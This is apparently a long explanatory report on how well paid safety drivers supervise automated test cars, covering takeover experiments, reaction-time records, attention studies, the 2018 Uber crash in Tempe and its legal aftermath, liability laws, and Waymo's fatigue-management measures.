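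For the third experiment, Victor's team gave 60 people half an hour of training, usually in a classroom a few days beforehand. The training covered the system's limits and included a video in which the driver had to avoid an obstacle the car had not detected. Half the participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen people crashed, nine from the hands-on group and seven from the other.

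Of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 (28%) hit it. The researchers attributed this to an expectation mismatch, in which the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. They compared it to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for the rest. Many said they had realised too late that they had to act.

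Most of these drivers were still checking on the car, so expectation mismatch is different from complacency, and a camera tracking their eyes would have detected little wrong. Looking away still played some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced off the road during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not.

The test track may have made people more passive than they would be in traffic. Test leaders were in the car, there was no other traffic, and the obstacle was plastic or inflatable. Some people said afterwards that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous. Each group in the third experiment had only 15 people, so a modest benefit from keeping hands on the wheel could have gone undetected.

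Safety drivers know from experience that their car makes mistakes, so they should trust it less than Volvo's office staff did. However, a mature test car deals correctly with nearly every parked vehicle it meets, so it is reasonable for drivers to expect it to cope with the next one. They have another reason to wait before taking over if their employer wants them to see what the software can do.

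### When the car asks first

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes a repeat of the test with the same obstacle but a car that needed no supervision. The car asked drivers to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach the obstacle, and none of them crashed. Nobody crashed in a comparison group either, where drivers steered for themselves while cruise control kept their distance from the car in front. These results show that the obstacle was avoidable, which strengthens the case that supervising a near-perfect system had caused the earlier crashes.

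In another of Pipkorn's experiments, 17 drivers had to steer through simulated roadworks after up to 14 minutes of automated driving. None hit a cone, and they drove about as well as they had when driving manually.

Simulator studies had found much worse driving after a takeover. Pipkorn suggests that timing explains part of the difference. In those studies, the takeover request typically came as the hazard appeared, so drivers had less time to avoid it because they first had to find the wheel and pedals. Pipkorn's drivers had finished preparing before they saw the obstacle. They also knew from the request that avoiding it was their job, which removed the expectation mismatch.

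Drivers can take control before they are ready, even with a warning. Pipkorn also tested 30 people in real traffic, where they could read or use a phone until the car signalled them to take over. All of them switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but about 5% did so without first looking at the road. Drivers took 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they did in manual driving.

Pipkorn's results are compatible with Victor's because they concern a car that can detect in advance when a person will need to take over. A safety driver mostly deals with failures that the car has not detected. Safety drivers have an advantage over someone reading a phone, since their eyes should already be on the road and their hands near the wheel, but the drivers who hit the rubbish bag were also watching the road.

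### Reaction times in California's test records

Records of paid test drivers suggest faster responses than most experiments do. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed disengagements that companies reported to California and found an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds. Reaction times varied with the type of disengagement, type of road and number of miles driven. A later analysis by Francesca Favarò and others, which Liang and colleagues cite, covered 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds.

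Trained drivers who are already watching the road may well be this quick, but it is unclear what the companies were timing. Banerjee and colleagues describe the reaction time as the time the driver took to disengage from autonomous mode. Timing can start at the alarm if the system raises one, but when drivers act on their own judgement, someone would have to decide from the recordings when the hazard became recognisable. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites a study of 159,840 disengagements in California that stressed the need to separate those started by the system from those started by the driver. An average that mixes the two is a poor measure of how quickly drivers take over without an alarm.

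The companies also reported on themselves, each in its own format, and only some gave reaction times. Two of the 12 companies in Banerjee's data described all their disengagements as planned tests. More fundamentally, the average leaves out the slowest responses, because a hazard the driver never noticed produces no disengagement and so no reaction time.

Banerjee and colleagues counted 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, or one accident for every 127 disengagements. This suggests drivers handled most takeovers safely, although many disengagements were precautions and may have involved no danger.

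California required reaction times only in the early versions of its annual report, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), which covers 2015 to 2017, so nobody can update these figures from the same source. Test cars in those years failed much more often than the best ones do now, so their drivers had more practice at taking over and more reason to expect failures.

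### What a second of delay costs

At 30 mph, each second of delay adds 13.4 metres to a car's stopping distance. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 18 metres at a steady 5 m/s², which is fairly hard braking. Only 17% of motorists braked harder than this at any point in the most threatening approaches that Wang and Zhou reviewed.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to stop |
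|---|---|---|
| 0.83 s (average in the early California records) | 11 m | 29 m |
| 1.83 s (one second later) | 25 m | 43 m |
| 2.72 s (average across experiments) | 36 m | 54 m |
| 3.10 s (slowest company average in California) | 42 m | 60 m |

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 30 mph and does not react. A driver who brakes after 0.83 seconds stops about a metre short. A driver who waits one second longer to see whether the car will brake hits the pedestrian at about 25 mph. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to brake hits the pedestrian at the full 30 mph, before touching the brake.

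Braking harder only partly makes up for this. The median peak deceleration in Wang and Zhou's most threatening approaches was 3.3 m/s², which would give a braking distance of 27 metres if the driver held it steadily. Braking at 5 m/s² instead saves about 9 metres, the same as recognising the hazard 0.7 seconds sooner.

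## Do paid safety drivers lose attention on the road?

Most of the evidence on attention comes from motorists in simulators or on test tracks. The evidence on people who supervise automated cars on public roads is more limited, and it conflicts. Cameras recorded Google employees asleep at the wheel, but professional safety drivers in China say they concentrate harder when supervising than when driving.

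### Employees on the freeway

In Google's freeway trial of 2012 and 2013, employee volunteers had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do. Google told them that the system was experimental and that they had to monitor it, and they knew that the company was monitoring them.

According to Favaro and colleagues, some participants still used phones and other devices extensively and took their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps, nodding off for a few seconds, and others slept for longer. By the end, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point. Google saw incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes. This difference was evident within two weeks of regular use.

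A longer session leaves more time for at least one lapse, so some difference would appear even if attention never faded. But if lapses came at a steady rate, the long sessions would have to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce these figures. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes, the long ones would have to average more than an hour and a half. Unless the employees made very long drives, they probably became less careful as a session went on.

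The trial is a poor guide to how professionals behave, because the employees were trying out a new system and their jobs did not depend on how well they watched it. Much of what they did wrong was deliberate, such as using a phone, and an employer can forbid that, but a rule can't prevent drowsiness. Favaro and colleagues cite research that found microsleeps in highly trained airline pilots during passive monitoring, so training may not prevent them.

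Waymo's decision to move to level 4 after the trial concerned its product, not its test drivers. A carmaker has little control over how its customers behave, but it can train its test drivers, limit their hours and replace them. Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress the trial's results, since it offers the level 4 alternative.

### Professionals on city streets

Chu and colleagues recruited their 26 safety drivers through professional communities, social media and personal contacts. Two researchers interviewed each driver remotely for about an hour between March and July 2022. All but two of the drivers were men. The drivers had between six months and five and a half years of experience, and nine had already left their jobs.

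Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said they needed to pay much more attention when supervising than when driving themselves. Few said that their attention declined, even over long periods, and some said it increased. One said, "The more time you spend driving, the more tense you become."

Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the drivers' regular breaks and short stints, typically of an hour at most. Breaks and short stints can't be the whole explanation, because attention fades in much less than an hour in laboratory tests, and Google's employees had lapses in most sessions of more than half an hour.

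Personal danger may also have kept the Chinese drivers alert. One said he prayed every morning to come home safely. But Google's employees were also in danger, at freeway speeds, and some fell asleep. Danger probably keeps people alert only if something reminds them of it, and the Chinese drivers had plenty of reminders. The man who prayed had almost hit an obstacle after an engineer told him a fault was fixed. Another driver described a software update that brought many strange problems, which the engineers could not explain.

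Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may also have been reluctant to admit lapses, since an admission could damage their careers. However, nine had left their jobs and so had less reason to hide lapses, and at least seven of these must have been among the 24 who reported paying more attention. One interviewee also admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, despite knowing this was wrong.

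A bigger problem is that honest people can misjudge their own attention. Favaro and colleagues note that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy. Greenlee's participants also became less reliable over time even though they were working hard. The Chinese interviews are therefore good evidence that supervising is tiring, but much weaker evidence that a driver would spot a hazard as reliably after 50 minutes as after five.

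The remaining explanation is that busy streets hold a driver's attention. Researchers in Sydney collected some evidence on this by observing people instead of asking them. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023), seven people, none of them professionals, acted as safety drivers on repeated laps of an urban route.

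An infrared camera recorded which way each person's head was pointing, while the car's sensors located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers focused on a T-junction where the car turned into a busy street, and calculated what share of these vehicles and pedestrians the person had faced. An algorithm then sorted the 25 laps into "regular" and "low" attention. People faced 30% to 60% of the vehicles on regular laps, and at most 20% on low-attention laps with few pedestrians.

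| Attention | Lap 1 | Lap 2 | Lap 3 | Laps 4 to 7 (one driver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Low | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

All seven people showed regular attention on the first lap. Two kept it up throughout, four fluctuated, and one dropped to low attention and stayed there. Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the change to growing confidence in the car.

Seven people are too few to establish this. Four of them changed category between the first and second laps, all for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Attention did not decline further on the third lap, and five of the ten low-attention laps came from the one person who drove seven laps.

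It is also unclear whether the people who looked around less were less attentive. People look around more at an unfamiliar junction, and the sensors counted parked cars, which a driver can sensibly ignore on a second visit. The camera tracked head movements, not eye movements. The algorithm had to sort the laps into two groups, so it would label some "low" even if everyone was watching well enough. Still, the results don't support the idea that a busy street is enough to keep people looking around.

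### Failures that test drivers caught

Records from California are a rare indication of whether paid drivers catch dangerous errors. Dixit and colleagues report that Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode between September 2014 and November 2015. In that period, Google reported 69 cases in which safety required the driver to take over and the driver did so unprompted. The company simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over and concluded that 13 of the cases, or about one for every 33,000 miles driven, would have ended in a collision.

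In the same period, no company reported an accident in which its automated car was at fault. Google's drivers seem to have coped well with very rare failures. But 13 failures is a small sample. Drivers who missed one such failure in five would still have about a 5% chance of catching 13 in a row. In February 2016, a Google car collided with another vehicle after wrongly predicting that the other vehicle would give way. The test driver had not taken over.

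These drivers had much more preparation than the 2012 volunteers. They had to prove their skills on a test course, and Google told them to take over as often as they felt necessary, even for comfort. They probably intervened far more than 69 times, which would have kept them in practice and given them a reason to keep watching.

The records also contain weak evidence of complacency. As a company's cars accumulated miles, its drivers took slightly longer to respond when the system failed and alerted them, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. The correlation was 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. Mileage was also counted for the whole fleet rather than for each driver, so the figures can't show that individuals became slower. Reaction times to an alert also don't measure how well a driver was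 watching beforehand.

### Motorists over weeks of ordinary driving

The longest observations on real roads come from private motorists using level 2 systems. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, lent cars to 30 commuters who had never used such a system and filmed them for six to eight weeks. For each week, the researchers analysed footage from one ordinary day and one day when they had asked the driver to leave the automation off. They covered the display when first viewing the footage, so that whoever judged the driver's behaviour could not see whether the automation was on.

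The commuters showed no more fatigue or fidgeting with the automation on than on days without it. They also spent about as much time on side tasks overall, although they listened to the radio more. They looked worse when the researchers compared automated and manual driving on the same day. That comparison is probably biased against the automation, because drivers used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks. The manual stretches were therefore likely to be the difficult ones, when few people would reach for a phone.

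The commuters sent more text messages as the weeks went by, but they also did so when driving manually, so they may have become used to the car or the cameras. A more worrying sign is that the cars had to warn drivers more often for letting go of the wheel or looking away.

Strayer and colleagues also tested the commuters on two stretches of highway before and after these weeks. At first, they paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving manually. By the end, their attention during automated driving had fallen on the simpler stretch, but recordings of their brain activity showed no such decline.

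Other studies of motorists also suggest that people try to supervise the automation, at least at first. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* found that motorists new to level 2 systems were as alert on real roads with the automation on as when driving manually. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* found that new users kept their attention on the road, but cautions that they had plenty of training and a researcher in the car.

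Having a researcher in the car may make drivers much less likely to do side tasks. Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies of 1,482 people and found that motorists looked away from the road more when a level 2 system was on. In simulators they also did many more side tasks, but on real roads the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. An experimenter was in the car in all but one of the road studies. An engineer in the next seat might have a similar effect on a safety driver. A safety driver who works alone may be monitored only by a camera, and Google's employees used their phones even though they knew the company was monitoring them.

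Some of the most reassuring results come from studies that look only at moments when the automation switched off. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined 18,928 such moments and classed 8,729 as "tricky situations". It concluded that these Tesla drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they anticipated problems or responded in time.

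Elon Musk promoted the finding as evidence that Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, did not make drivers inattentive. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argues that the paper falls well short of proving this. The data contained no crashes and, like California's reaction-time data, could omit hazards that the driver never noticed.

The same problem affects the takeovers that Wang and Zhou analysed. In 65.6% of those involving braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Motorists therefore often intervene without waiting for the car, but the figure does not measure how often they fail to intervene when they should. A later MIT study, described by InsideEVs, found that drivers glanced away from the road more with Autopilot on.

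Counts of warnings can mislead too. *Finding windows of opportunity* followed 14 new Autopilot users for a month. Over that time, they responded faster to reminders, and the car locked them out of Autopilot less often for ignoring reminders. They may have been watching the road more, or they may have learned how long they could look away.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure attention differently. The Chinese drivers described how hard they tried, while Google's cameras recorded what people did. A driver can try hard and still have lapses without noticing them. But the difference in measurement doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Strayer's commuters were also filmed and mostly behaved well.

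The type of road is the best-supported explanation, since the commuters' attention dropped on the simpler highway. *Driver behavior and workload in an on-road automated vehicle* also supports it, having tested 16 people on Dutch highways and found that their workload rose with the complexity of the traffic. The contrast between Google's freeway and the Chinese city streets fits this pattern, though the Sydney laps suggest that a busy street isn't always enough to keep drivers attentive.

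How often the system makes mistakes probably matters as much, but there is less direct evidence. Dixit and colleagues found that in months when the automated systems switched themselves off more often per mile, drivers also chose to take over more often (a correlation of 0.73). They attributed this to lower trust, although cars that fail more also give drivers more good reasons to step in. If trust is the cause, the Chinese drivers' vigilance may fade as their cars improve. One of them said she felt much better after moving from a company whose cars often braked abruptly to one whose cars drove smoothly. She was talking about her mood, but a smooth car also gives a driver less reason to stay on guard.

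The effect of stint length is harder to separate from other factors. Google's figures suggest that it matters on freeways, where there is little to see. On city streets, the only evidence that professionals can concentrate for an hour is what they say themselves.

None of these studies followed shuttle attendants or observers in automated trucks. A truck observer on a long motorway run could face the worst combination of conditions for staying attentive, with hours at a stretch on a simple road in a vehicle that rarely makes a mistake.

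## Who is responsible when a safety driver fails to act?

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was on, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving test car. A court later convicted Vasquez, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

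### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report draws on the car's data and on footage from a camera that faced the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
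|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
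| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when Vasquez steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It therefore treated her as stationary, or as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane.

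By the time the system predicted a collision, the car could no longer stop without exceeding Uber's cap on automatic braking of 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Uber had also added a one-second pause before emergency braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake up to the cap only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The pause was partly meant to let the driver take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began.

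Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She had looked there for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes (34%) that the car had been moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time. On the same stretch of road during her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Accounts differ on how long the Uber safety driver had been at work because they start counting at different points. Her shift began at 7:30 pm, almost two and a half hours before the crash. She had been driving for about 45 minutes, 39 of them on public roads and a few inside Uber's depot. The often-quoted 19 minutes runs from when she last switched the automation on, after a few seconds of manual driving.

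The safety driver was streaming a television show, which she had started at 9:16 pm, before the car reached a public road, according to records. Her attention could have faded over 39 minutes, but that doesn't explain the streaming. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the reduced checking that comes with a reliable system. That is plausible, since she had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

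### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber's rules for its drivers were strict on paper. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, applicants needed one to three years of driving experience, depending on their age, and a fairly clean driving record. They also had to pass a criminal background check and a driving knowledge test, then complete three weeks of training. On the road, drivers had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, intervene in any unsafe manoeuvre, and record the car's errors on a tablet.

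Uber sorted misconduct into three levels. Hitting a kerb was "negligence" and led to retraining. Running a red light was "serious", and a repeat within 90 days could lead to dismissal. Handling a phone while operating a car was "critical" and led to dismissal. Vasquez had signed an agreement to follow the company's driver policies, and posters at the depot warned against using phones. She had no disciplinary record and had earned a bonus for her work in late 2017.

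Enforcement was much weaker. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the footage, and Uber said its spot checks usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and, despite its own policy, retrained the other nine. The true number of offenders was probably higher, since checks were so rare. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

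Uber had also removed the second person from the car. When Vasquez joined in 2017, one operator watched the road from the driver's seat while another recorded events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver, saying that a new tablet made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or a phone. (How much a second person helps is a question for the next section.)

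Some of Uber's staff were worried about the removal of the second operator. Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame* reprints Lauren Smiley's 2022 Wired feature, for which she interviewed former employees. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change. Two operators whom Uber had fired for taking photographs said they would not have done so with someone beside them. One of them had designed the poster warning against phones. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's truck division emailed executives, urging them to restore the second operator and shrink the fleet.

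Finally, Volvo had fitted the car with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict before testing resumed that December, which suggests that Uber could have kept this protection if it had been willing to delay testing.

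Each of these decisions had a reason, but together they left one person to catch the software's mistakes, with nobody checking whether she was watching.

### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation, which it put down to her being "visually distracted" by her own phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber's self-driving division:

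- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

It attributed all three to the division's "inadequate safety culture". Another factor was that the pedestrian, Herzberg, crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired; she had methamphetamine in her blood. A further factor was that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car.

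The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign fault, so its statement of probable cause does not rank the parties by guilt. By law, its reports can't be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Its use of the term "probable cause" is unrelated to the standard police must meet for an arrest.

### One conviction

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days of the crash, and later with her parents and son. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by avoiding a civil case the company also avoided a possible legal precedent on liability.

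The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had a conflict of interest, so it asked another county to decide whether to charge Uber. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, that county's attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death*.

In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She faced four to eight years in prison, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame.

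The plea meant that no jury decided the hardest legal question, which was whom Vasquez should be compared with. To convict her of negligent homicide, a jury would have had to find that she "grossly deviated" from the care a reasonable person would take. The prosecution compared her with an ordinary motorist, while her lawyers wanted her compared with the operator of a self-driving Uber, for whom distraction was a known effect of the job.

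### The case against Vasquez

According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the court that the defendant "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. She knew the rule about phones, and her brakes and steering worked. Tempe police concluded that she could have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg if she had been watching.

Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. In a 2021 filing, they said she was only listening to the show on her personal phone, which lay on the passenger seat, and was using the work phone by her knee to monitor the company's Slack messages. This contradicted her 2018 statement to the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the tablet. The tablet's records showed no activity at the time.

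If her lawyers were right, the NTSB was wrong about which phone distracted her, and the lapse looks less selfish, though it would still be a lapse. Several former employees told Smiley that solo operators were supposed to check Slack during breaks or after pulling over, but her lawyers said operators had to monitor it continuously.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 74 metres ahead and entering the next lane. A driver braking at the 5 m/s² assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example would have had 1.8 seconds to react, and one braking as hard as the car allowed would have had about 2.7 seconds. Test drivers in California's early records took 1.14 seconds on average, so a driver who reacted that quickly would have stopped in time.

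Even a driver who was slower to react might have saved Herzberg. In most of Volvo's simulations, braking 1.4 seconds before impact slowed the car enough to give her time to walk clear.

Darkness is a weak excuse, because investigators who visited at the same time of night found the road much brighter than it looks in the car's video. Herzberg appears in the video only two seconds before impact, and Tempe's police chief at first said that the crash would have been hard to avoid.

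Still, Vasquez might not have responded even if she had been watching the road. Many of the drivers who hit the obstacle in the Swedish test-track experiments were looking at it. But the evidence shows she probably could have prevented the death by watching, which is enough to make her responsible for looking away.

### The case against the job

Those who defend Vasquez argue that Uber gave her work that people do badly and then removed most of what might have helped her do it. "We owed Rafaela better oversight and support," Barentine told Smiley. A manager in Pittsburgh called it absurd to blame one person, because Uber "had to know this would happen". Other colleagues disagreed, including one of the operators fired for taking a photograph, who said that what Vasquez did went far beyond his own lapse.

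These positions can be reconciled, because an individual can be to blame for breaking a rule while the employer is to blame for relying on everyone to follow it all the time. Vasquez could have avoided her lapse by leaving the show off. But Uber had 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught 18 people using phones, so it could predict that some operator would be looking at a phone when the software failed, even if it couldn't predict which one.

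In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can bear the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which operators struggled to understand what complex equipment was doing.

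The legal outcome in Tempe fits her argument well. Uber, which designed the software and the job, paid settlements, while its hourly employee was convicted of a crime. The month after prosecutors cleared Uber, its self-driving division received a $1 billion investment, according to Nieman Storyboard.

Elish's argument fits the case less well in other respects. Vasquez did not absorb all the blame. Much of the NTSB's report is about Uber's failings, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing, and Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid off nearly 300 people there. Vasquez also had more control than the argument assumes. She could have stopped the car by pressing the brake, and the equipment did not confuse her, since she wasn't watching it. But she could not control whether she worked alone, whether the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was switched on, or whether anyone checked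 the footage.

Elish's argument would apply better to a driver who was watching the road, expected the car to brake, and acted a second too late. That driver would have broken no rule, but could still be blamed as the person in the driver's seat.

### Blamed for acting and for not acting

Chinese safety drivers said that when a test car breaks a traffic law, the person in the driver's seat loses points from their licence, even if the system alone caused the violation. One driver told Chu and colleagues that his company paid some compensation but could not restore the points. The loss matters because these people drive for a living, and a bad record can keep them out of other driving jobs.

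Two-thirds of the 26 drivers said their company's way of assigning responsibility was unfair to them. Eight said they could face punishment or dismissal over an accident. One company had a "zero-tolerance policy" and held safety drivers responsible for any accident, reasoning that it had hired them to prevent accidents. Another held experienced drivers responsible for accidents caused by the newcomers they had trained.

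Some companies tried to separate the driver's errors from the car's. A driver might bear less responsibility if the system was in control, unless they had been asleep, on the phone or even drinking water. But one interviewee said this didn't help much, because if he took over just before an accident, the company might say he had helped cause it, and if he didn't, he had failed to do his job. Another said that drivers always grab the wheel by instinct at the last moment, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the driver or the car caused the accident.

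A company that accepts full responsibility only when the driver has not intervened also gives drivers a legal incentive to do nothing when they see a crash coming. The interviewees said they would take over anyway, even if it was too late to help, but one said he couldn't be sure his colleagues would.

These accounts come from one side of a dispute about fairness, and Chu and colleagues did not check them against company records. But the bind the accounts describe follows from the rules, whichever company applies them, unless someone can establish from the recordings when a competent driver should have acted.

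### Who the law holds responsible now

Recent laws have begun to move responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to the company, but mostly for vehicles that no longer need a safety driver. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the clearest example, a company must answer for how a vehicle drives itself once the government has authorised it as self-driving. Prosecutors generally can't charge the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", with offences such as dangerous driving that occur while the system is in control. The user-in-charge must still take over if the vehicle signals in good time, but doesn't have to watch for failures the system doesn't detect.

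A safety driver's job is to watch for such failures. A prototype is not authorised under the Act, so its safety driver has no immunity and remains responsible as a driver. The same appears to be true of the people supervising Uber and Wayve's cars in London, which run under ordinary private hire licences. The government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

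Other places make a similar distinction. California's vehicle code treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator of an automated vehicle. If the seat is empty, the operator is whoever caused the system to start driving. In Shenzhen, in southern China, rules introduced in August 2022 make the driver liable when an automated car with a driver is at fault in an accident. The driver can seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. If the car has no driver, its owner or manager is liable. A company that removes its safety driver therefore also removes the person the law would otherwise hold responsible first.

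Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025, a Miami jury considered a fatal crash in which a private motorist using Tesla's Autopilot had bent down to look for his phone. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. A safety driver's case would differ because employers are usually liable for damage their staff carelessly cause at work. The company would normally pay the victims whether the software or the driver was at fault, but the driver would still personally face any criminal sentence or licence points.

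## What keeps a supervisor alert, and how well does it work?

Uber banned phones and put a camera in every car, but its driver in Tempe still wasn't watching the road. Employers can also ask drivers how sleepy they feel, watch them in real time, give them small tasks, plan their breaks or put a second person in the car. In August 2022, Favaro and colleagues published Waymo's fatigue framework, which combines most of these methods and lists 20 measures to use before, during and after a drive.

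Waymo describes the measures in detail but has published little data on how well they work, and the framework gives no figures on whether specialists became less tired, missed fewer hazards or crashed less. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that most research on such measures concerns other kinds of work, and that many of the measures still need testing on people who supervise automated cars. They present the measures as recommendations and leave many decisions about breaks and schedules to the contractors that employ the specialists, so it is hard to tell how consistently anyone applies them.

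The framework mainly addresses fatigue. Choosing to watch a show and trusting the car too much are different problems, though some of the same measures may help.

### Asking drivers how sleepy they are

When specialists start or resume supervising, they fill in a short online survey. They rate their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). Anyone who reports 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher should consider an extra break and then repeat the survey. If the break hasn't helped, a supervisor can step in, for instance by moving the person to other work.

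The survey takes little time, and employers can use the answers to see which shifts tire people most. But it works only if drivers are honest. Favaro and colleagues say employers should not use the answers to judge performance, since drivers would then have a reason to claim they were alert. Drivers may doubt that employers will follow this advice, because supervisors see the answers and drivers can eventually lose permission to operate the cars if they are repeatedly fatigued.

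Even honest answers measure only sleepiness, and people can get worse at spotting hazards before they feel sleepy. A driver could truthfully report a 3 and still miss a pedestrian. A survey at the start of a stint also can't detect drowsiness that develops an hour later.

### Cameras and the people behind them

A driver monitoring system uses cameras and software to estimate from a person's eyes, head and posture whether they are attentive. Under Waymo's framework, software that detects fatigue or distraction alerts the driver with, for example, a tone, a flashing light and a vibrating seat. It also sends live video to several trained people, who each rate the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Face-rubbing and restless movements suggest moderate drowsiness. At the next level, the eyes may stay closed for two seconds or more. A car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in two seconds.

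The raters also check on every driver periodically. They do not know which videos the software has flagged, so the flags can't influence their ratings. If one rater sees severe fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor acts immediately and other raters confirm the rating afterwards. The supervisor can suggest a break or send someone to retrieve the car and its driver.

Uber recorded its drivers but left most of the footage unwatched. Live checks fix that weakness, though they require staff. In Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022), Favaro said cameras could help but technology alone was not the solution.

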